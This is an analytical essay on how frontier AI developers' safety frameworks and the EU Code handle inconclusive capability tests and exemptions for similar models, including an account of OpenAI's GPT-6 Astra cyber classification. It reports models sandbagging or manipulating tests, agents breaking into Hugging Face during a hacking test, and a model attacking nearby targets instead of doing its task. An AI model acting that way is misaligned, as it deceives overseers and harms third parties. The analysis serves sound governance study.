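On 19 November, Techkoll reported in *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If this refers to the automated-research threshold, Anthropic would have to submit any heavily redacted Risk Report on the model to an outside reviewer.

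### OpenAI's reliance on judgement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a preset score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study.

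OpenAI's framework describes a negative finding only for models whose automated scores stayed below the indicative thresholds. A model that exceeded one should therefore get either a positive finding or further study, which resembles a weak presumption. But OpenAI also bases the determination on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and the framework has no rule for cases where the further study is also inconclusive. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in 2025 without definitive evidence, but it could have decided otherwise under the framework.

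Other passages come closer to a default. If a model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), OpenAI commits to either finding a test method that overcomes this or using "a conservative upper bound" on the model's real performance. It also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. The wording is strongest for the Critical tier. Models that have reached it, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, need additional safeguards during development. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

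OpenAI must run the automated tests on every covered model before deploying it. It does not promise to treat an untested model as High in the meantime, for example when deciding how securely to store it.

### Other developers

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, wrote the most direct clause on missing tests. Under its 2024 policy, if a model passed a set score on a public coding benchmark before the company had adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, Magic would halt further development until the tests were ready. This trigger is easy to check and doesn't require an estimate of how dangerous the model is.

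Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies on early-warning tests with an alert threshold below the dangerous level. If a model reaches the threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the dangerous level and prepares a response, so the outcome depends on judgement. In August 2025, after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google went further than the framework required and added safeguards as a precaution while it continued testing.

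The 2025 frameworks of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon apply their main measures when a model is found to have reached a threshold. Microsoft first checks leading indicators and studies in depth only the models they flag. None of the three promises to treat a model with inconclusive results as if it had reached the threshold. xAI's framework from the same year depends less on capability, because it mainly limits how the released system may behave. For example, the system must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about weapons. Under such a rule, uncertainty about a model's abilities has no consequence as long as the model refuses often enough in tests.

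METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in 2025. The common elements it identified include capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting deployment or development, but not a default for inconclusive tests. The table compares the rules in the versions described above.

| Policy | Trigger | Who decides | Standard | Consequence |
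|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | No adequate showing that the model is below a threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Capabilities "sufficiently far" from the threshold | ASL-3 safeguards and a follow-up assessment |
| Anthropic, version 3.1, automated research | Finding that the model has crossed the threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "If we determine" | Risk Report; delay in two competitor scenarios |
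| OpenAI, High | Test results and other evidence | OpenAI leadership, on its committee's advice | Holistic judgement | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finding or forecast | OpenAI leadership, on its committee's advice | Holistic judgement | Safeguards during development; halt until specified |
| Magic | Benchmark score passed without adequate tests | Magic | Score fixed in advance | Halt to development |
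| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold reached | Google's internal governance bodies | Closeness to the dangerous level | Response plan |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Finding that the model has reached a threshold | The company | Differs by company | Safeguards, or no release |
| xAI | Test of the system's behaviour | xAI | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | Changes before release |

Only Magic's policy and Anthropic's earlier one contain a full default. OpenAI's has parts of one, and the others rely on judgement or cover only positive evaluation results.

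### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of its GPT-6 Astra model shows how a developer can act on doubt even without a clause requiring it to. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

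A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Tests completed within a few days could hardly prove that either condition was met, but they made both hard to rule out.

Because of this doubt, OpenAI immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. It would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

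Read literally, the framework's Critical rule might have required a complete halt. OpenAI did not explain in its statements why that requirement did not apply. Perhaps the company had not yet found that the model was Critical, only that it might be. Or perhaps it specified suitable controls on the same day, which would have ended the halt as soon as it began. If the first explanation is right, doubt alone does not trigger the framework's strictest consequence.

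#### Which measures followed from the doubt

The company was also responding to an earlier incident. In July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. According to Fortune (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. A default that takes effect only at release would not have covered the unreleased model.

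On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It cited both the incident and the evidence about Astra. Its later account links the pause only to the incident, so the pause is weak evidence of what a "cannot rule out" finding achieves.

Other measures followed more clearly from the finding. OpenAI applied its strictest security level to work involving Astra because it had determined that the model "may" be Critical, and many Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August. It already monitored its strongest models when they used tools in training and evaluation runs, and after the finding it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

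The monitoring system contains a small presumption. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Unlike the broader framework, this rule has a fixed deadline, a high standard of proof and a default outcome when doubt remains. An unnecessary pause also does little harm, which makes a strict rule easier to accept.

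#### The September classification

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. One piece of evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to write working attacks on known flaws. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

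Expert-led tests were more decisive. Astra built a chain of attacks that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. Unlike the results of a test based on known flaws, these results bear directly on the first condition for Critical.

Despite Astra's classification, OpenAI could deploy it under the framework once the company was satisfied that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it announced on the same day that they did. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate systems also screen requests. The framework gives no figure for a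 sufficient refusal rate, so this decision was also a matter of judgement.

Because the later tests confirmed the suspicion, OpenAI would have had to take most of the early precautions anyway. If the tests had placed Astra at High, the company would have unnecessarily delayed a valuable model for several weeks. A developer that expects such false alarms has a reason to describe doubtful results as reassuring, and a binding default would remove that option.

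### Why tests leave so much doubt

A test is saturated when a model scores at or near the maximum, and it then no longer shows the limit of the model's ability. Astra's perfect score showed that it was good at exploiting known flaws, but not whether it would find unknown ones. A developer can't use a saturated test to prove that its model is below a threshold. Newer, harder tests are often small, so their scores are imprecise. If a model solves half of 20 tasks, its score has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

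Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet its recommended standard on sabotage, partly because AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing". For the most advanced models it recommends very high standards of evidence, because the models may have produced much of the analysis. Since a model that hides an ability gives the same test result as one that lacks it, a showing that relies on poor scores also needs evidence that the model performed as well as it could.

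Cheating makes scores harder to interpret even when a model is trying its best. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face incident, in a simulated environment with tempting targets nearby. In 56% of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break into those targets instead of solving the task. Astra never did, which is encouraging, but if OpenAI ran 100 such tests, Astra's true rate could still be about 3%.

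Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 50%, and a model solves 45 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 25 and fails 30. The model scores 45% if testers count the cheating as failure and 70% if they count it as success.

| Treatment of cheating | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 45 of 100, or 45% | Below the threshold |
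| Count it as success | 70 of 100, or 70% | Above the threshold |
| Leave those tasks out | 45 of 75, or 60% | Above the threshold |

None of the three figures measures the model's true ability. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so the lowest figure is a lower bound. The highest probably overstates its skill at the task itself, although in a cybersecurity test, breaking out of the test environment is also evidence of hacking ability. A developer with a strict default could not rely on the 45% and would have to either rerun the 25 tasks with the opportunity to cheat removed or accept the stronger safeguards.

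Showing that a weak model lacks a dangerous capability is fairly easy, because the model falls far short of the threshold. This becomes harder as models improve and the gap shrinks, as Anthropic found with automated research. A strict default would then put nearly every leading model in the higher tier, and the threshold would no longer distinguish between them.

### The developer as judge and author

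The decision-makers in these frameworks work for the company whose product is at stake. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group's participation. The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is a member of staff, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Unlike a provider under Article 52, a developer applying its own default does not have to persuade anyone outside the company.

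The precautions taken for Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent, Deep Think and Astra suggest that companies sometimes apply stronger safeguards when they are unsure whether a model needs them, even when this has significant drawbacks for them. But these are the cases that companies chose to announce. If a company had similar doubts about another model and decided that the evidence was good enough, outsiders would probably see only a clean test report. The public record therefore can't show how often doubt leads to stronger safeguards.

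A company can also change the rule when it becomes burdensome. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the document eleven days after announcing that Astra might be Critical. The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

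Anthropic's revision raises the problem more sharply because the company removed the default soon after admitting that it was becoming difficult to show that a model was below the threshold. It attributes the rewrite to competition, and its argument has some force, since one company's restraint may prevent little harm if rivals will release equally capable models anyway. But that argument concerns what a company should do once it suspects that a model is dangerous, and does not explain why doubt about a model should no longer be grounds for suspicion. Anthropic could have kept treating the threshold as crossed whenever it could not show otherwise, and made only the resulting delay depend on competitors.

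#### Outside review

Outside review could address the problem of companies judging their own models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, dispute resolution and publication. These assessors can observe much that outsiders can't. But OpenAI still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is a separate question from whether its safeguards work.

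Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers can criticise the company's reasoning in public, which could embarrass it, but they can't make it apply the higher tier. Organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic can't be reviewers. The policy asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report, which may be after the model's release. It also provides for a roughly annual third-party check, but only of whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

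Another approach makes doubt about capability less important. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November 2026, describes safeguards arranged by stage. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse at release. A model needs a safety review, which OpenAI conducts itself, to move to the next stage, and the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These controls apply from the start, so an untested model gets the strictest containment without any presumption about its abilities.

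#### Laws that require a framework

Laws such as SB 53 make it harder for developers to ignore their published promises. A large developer must follow its framework and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. California could therefore penalise a company that promised a default and then ignored it. But the developer writes the framework, so it can avoid this risk by promising only to use its judgement. The law may discourage firm defaults, since a company is easier to sue over a precise promise than a vague one.

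The enforceable document may also differ from the one the public knows. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If a promise appears only in that policy, California may not be able to enforce it under SB 53's requirement that developers follow their frameworks.

Anthropic's chief executive has called for legislation that goes further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for AI laws and wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's policy describes one version of such a requirement, in which outside bodies would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Developers would again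 have to make the case that Anthropic's earlier policy demanded, but they could no longer judge it themselves or drop the requirement. Anthropic adds that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so developers would not need a new one for every release.

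## Exemptions for models no more capable than one already assessed

Developers already use one safety analysis to cover several models. When a company releases a smaller or slightly improved version of a large model it recently assessed, repeating every test would mostly reproduce the earlier results. Several rules therefore let developers skip some or all of the assessment if they show that the new model adds little to one already assessed. This works as a presumption in the developer's favour that a sufficiently similar model is about as safe as the old one.

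Such a rule has four parts. The reference model is the assessed model with which the developer compares the new one. The measure of difference can be benchmark scores, training compute or the time since the last assessment. The margin is how far the new model may exceed the reference and still qualify. The fourth part is what the developer may skip, from a few outside checks to the whole assessment. For example, the exemption that legislators removed from California's SB 1047 let developers skip nearly all duties for a qualifying model but allowed no margin, since the model had to score lower than the reference.

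### Saving evaluators' time

The main argument for the exemption is that skilled evaluators are scarce and should spend their time on new kinds of models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the EU's voluntary code for meeting the AI Act's duties, treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for evaluating most risks. Suppose a developer releases 12 models a year and must evaluate each for four risks, and each evaluation takes one team 20 days. That takes 960 team-days, or about four teams working all year. If only three of the models differ much from their predecessors and the rest are exempt, one team is enough.

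Anthropic's 2023 policy required new evaluations every three months. Anthropic later said this schedule made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. OpenAI says it relies on tests it can repeat with few resources because advances in reasoning let it improve and release models more often than before.

The argument mainly supports skipping work that needs human experts. It is much weaker for automated tests, which a developer can run on every release at little cost.

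### The EU Code of Practice

The Code's Safety and Security chapter contains the most detailed version of the exemption, which applies to signatories with models in the systemic-risk class. A model that qualifies stays in the class, but its provider has fewer duties. The provider compares the models separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for the exemption on cyberattacks and still need full treatment for manipulation.

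#### The safe reference model

A "safe reference model" must meet three conditions:

- The provider has completed a full risk assessment of it, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office. Alternatively, the model was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025.
- The provider knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models.
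- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The alternative in the first condition is generous, because a model released in June 2025 can be a reference even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard. Providers therefore don't have to assess old models just to use them for comparison. Those models fall further behind the frontier every year, so they will mostly serve as references for small new models.

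#### The similarly safe or safer model

The new model must also meet three conditions. After identifying the model's risks, the provider must not foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise. The model's scores on all relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. There must be no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

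The provider may still disregard minor gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk, and the Code gives no figure for "minor" or "negligible". But the provider must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information, so doubt should count against the exemption.

That requirement is hard to meet rigorously. Suppose both models answer about half of 400 benchmark questions correctly. Each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, and if those errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference is about 7 points. The new model could therefore be several points better than the reference even though their scores are equal. A careful provider would use more questions or require the new model to score clearly lower than the reference.

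The provider decides whether the model qualifies, without prior approval. Its report to the AI Office, normally received by the time of release, must explain how both models meet the conditions. The burden of production therefore rests on the provider from the start, while an outsider has to persuade the Office to look more closely.

#### What the provider may skip

| Duty for other systemic-risk models | For a similarly safe or safer model |
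|---|---|
| Have qualified independent evaluators test the model | Not required |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required |
| Update the report on the provider's most capable models at least every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish summaries of the report and the safety framework where needed to manage risks | No report summary; no framework summary if all the provider's models qualify |

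A provider using the Code's exemption still has to identify risks, run its own evaluations, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents, so the exemption is much narrower than SB 1047's. But nearly all the requirements it removes let outsiders check the provider's work, including its claim that the models are similar. The Code could instead have asked outside evaluators to check only that claim, which would take far less time than testing the model in full.

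#### When the reference loses its status

A model can stop being a safe reference if, for example, users discover that it helps with a dangerous task its testers overlooked. The provider then has six months to either find another suitable reference for each model that relied on it, or treat those models as subject to the whole chapter and complete the work it skipped.

If the reference model loses its status, a model cleared by comparison with it can keep its exemption for six months. By contrast, a provider contesting its classification under Article 52 of the AI Act has to comply while the question is open. Six months is a long time if the reference model has a serious flaw, because a similar model probably shares it.

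Other duties can require the provider to act before the six months end. The Code gives a serious incident involving a similar model as one example of a reason to update a report within a reasonable time. If the provider concludes that the new model's risks are unacceptable, it must also restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. The provider can therefore rely on the six-month period most safely when the reference model lost its status over a technicality, such as an error in its report.

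### Developers' triggers for fresh testing

Developers specify in their own frameworks how much a model must change before they test it again. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine of the twelve policies it compared cover how often the company evaluates its models. The exceptions were Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

#### Anthropic

The clearest trigger was in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. The company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. If it wasn't, "no further testing is necessary". A model was notably more capable if it met either of two tests:

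- Its performance on automated tests in risky areas had risen by as much as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" would bring. Effective compute combines training compute with improvements in algorithms.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements, such as better prompting, had accumulated since the assessment.

Anthropic used elapsed time as a proxy for these later improvements because it had no good way to measure their effect. Its Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at any time.

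The six-month test would often have applied first. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic illustrates a year of ordinary progress with three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold rise in effective compute. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes

12 × log 4 / log 9 ≈ 7.6 months

so the calendar would have triggered an assessment more than a month earlier.

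A fourfold margin is safe only if the reference model is far enough from the danger level. Anthropic's original 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer between tested models and the thresholds, so a model could grow fourfold before its next test without using up the buffer. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal forecasts because it considered the science too immature to say how large a buffer should be. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the new schedule as weaker and called for a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

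No margin applied if the reference model needed security that Anthropic did not yet have. The company would then pause training of any model with at least as much effective compute as the reference model until that security was in place.

Anthropic relied on the trigger for Claude Opus 4.1, which it released in August 2025, less than three months after Opus 4. In the system card (a published report on a model's testing), it explained that the new model met neither of the trigger's criteria relative to Opus 4, so its policy didn't require new evaluations. It ran automated tests anyway. Skipping the rest carried little risk because Opus 4 already had the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, and Opus 4.1 kept them.

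Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, has no numerical trigger. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish one within 30 days of finding that the model's risks significantly exceed those of the models it has analysed. Its regular Risk Reports cover all publicly released models, which limits how long a misjudged model can go without analysis.

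#### Google and OpenAI

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google fully assesses each new frontier model before its first outside release, although it may skip this for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs a new assessment only if it has materially improved and Google believes the improvement could undermine the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Google compares each version with the last one it fully assessed.

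Google's alert thresholds allow for improvement between assessments, so an alert should go off if a model might reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment. The company may test more often or move the thresholds if models improve faster than expected.

OpenAI's 2025 framework relies little on comparisons between models. The company periodically runs deeper studies to check that its automated tests still work. The framework covers all new frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers smaller updates only if their gains are unexpectedly significant. An update that seems minor can therefore escape testing if nobody notices how much it has improved. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and California's SB 53.

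| Rule | Compared with | Trigger for more testing or analysis |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | A safe reference model | Higher scores, a new risk scenario, or a change that materially raises risk |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Last comprehensively assessed model | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | All models with published risk analyses | "Significantly more capable", plus a report every three to six months |
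| Google, version 3.1 | Last fully assessed version | Material gain that could undermine the case for acceptable risk |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Fixed capability thresholds | Automated score that suggests a threshold may have been reached |

### How small steps add up

Suppose a developer may skip the full assessment if a model scores no more than 4% above its reference model. The developer fully tests a model that scores 50 on a benchmark, then releases five more, each scoring 3% higher than the one before.

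| Release | Score | Above the previous release | Above the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.5 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 53.0 | 3% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 54.6 | 3% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 56.3 | 3% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 58.0 | 3% | 15.9% |

If the developer compares each release with the previous one, all five qualify, and the last is about 16% above the only model that anyone fully tested. After n releases with a gain of g each, the total is

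(1 + g)^n − 1

so 24 such releases would double the score without a single new assessment. If the danger level were 56, release 4 would cross it unnoticed.

The problem disappears if the reference stays fixed until the developer completes another full assessment. Release 1 is 3% above the tested model and qualifies for the exemption. Release 2 is 6.1% above it, so it needs a full assessment and then becomes the new reference. Release 3 qualifies against release 2, but release 4 is again 6.1% above the reference and needs a full assessment. The developer fully assesses two of the five releases instead of none, and no exempt release is more than 4% above a tested model.

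Google's framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy both use a fixed reference. This limits total drift to the allowed margin, but the margin can be large. Under Anthropic's fourfold rule, effective compute could grow by 30% five times in a row, to 3.7 times its original level, without the compute test requiring a new assessment.

Whether the EU Code prevents drift depends on whether a model cleared by comparison can itself become a reference. The Code requires a newer reference model to have completed the full risk assessment. A provider could argue that its cleared model did so, because the rules for that assessment waive outside evaluation for similar models. But the clause on lost references describes the waived work as "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which suggests that a cleared model has not completed all of it. This second reading is better because it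 also serves the rule's purpose. The AI Office could settle the question with one sentence of guidance.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a similar weakness. A model counts as analysed if Anthropic has discussed its relevant risks in a system card or any other public document. If a short discussion that relies mostly on an earlier model's results is enough, each new release can become the reference for the next.

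### Other ways the comparison can fail

#### Missing a dangerous skill

An overall benchmark score can hide a large gain in one skill. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 20 of which concern growing viruses in a laboratory. The reference model answers 600 correctly, including 4 of the 20. The new model also answers 600 correctly, but gets 18 of the 20 right and does slightly worse elsewhere. The new model is far more useful to someone making a pathogen.

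This is more of a danger for Google's method than for the Code's. Google uses benchmarks of general capability, along with facts such as the model's size and origin, to decide whether a version has materially improved. It may add lightweight tests for specific dangers but doesn't promise to. The Code requires benchmarks that are relevant to the risk in question, and it also requires the provider to look for differences that the scores don't show.

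An error in the original assessment also affects every model that relies on it. If testers failed to draw out the reference model's full ability, a new model with the same hidden ability will look equally harmless. When Anthropic found such weaknesses in its tests in 2024, an employee commenting on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* defended the low risk rating by pointing out that the models were far from the thresholds. That defence weakens as models approach the thresholds, which is also when a developer has the most to gain from skipping a test.

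#### New tools and more computing time

A comparison can also miss gains that come from new tools or longer thinking time instead of training. In June 2025 OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of its o3 model that spends more time thinking. OpenAI referred users to the o3 system card for safety details because both products used the same underlying model. This is sound if testers gave o3 as much computing time as o3-pro gets, but otherwise the o3 results understate what o3-pro can do.

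The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes additional tools and more computing time during use among its examples of reasons to update a model's report. Anthropic's six-month rule also helped catch such changes, because it applied whether or not the company had trained the model further. Google checks for material changes when a round of post-training ends, so adding a new tool to an unchanged model would not trigger that check. Google tries to compensate by giving models suitable tools and computing time in the original assessment, but testers can't include tools that don't exist yet.

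#### Comparison with a rival's model

A developer usually knows too little about a competitor's model to use it as a reference. The Code requires sufficient knowledge of the reference model, and matching that model's published scores is not enough. The Code assumes a provider has this knowledge only if the provider has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.

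For security against theft, however, the Code does allow comparison with other companies' models. A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The comparison must be with a single version of another model, so a provider can't combine the best results of several. But the Code doesn't specify how to compare capabilities, and a model that is weaker overall could still be stronger in biology. The release of one powerful downloadable model could also exempt every weaker model from the commitment.

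When a Google model reaches a dangerous level of misuse capability, the company still assesses it, but may take into account that other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Releasing one more then probably adds little risk. If every developer reasons this way, these small risks can add up across the industry, because each release makes the next look less risky and nobody compares their models with a fixed baseline. Anthropic also considers competitors in its risk decisions, but in version 3.4 of its framework it promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.
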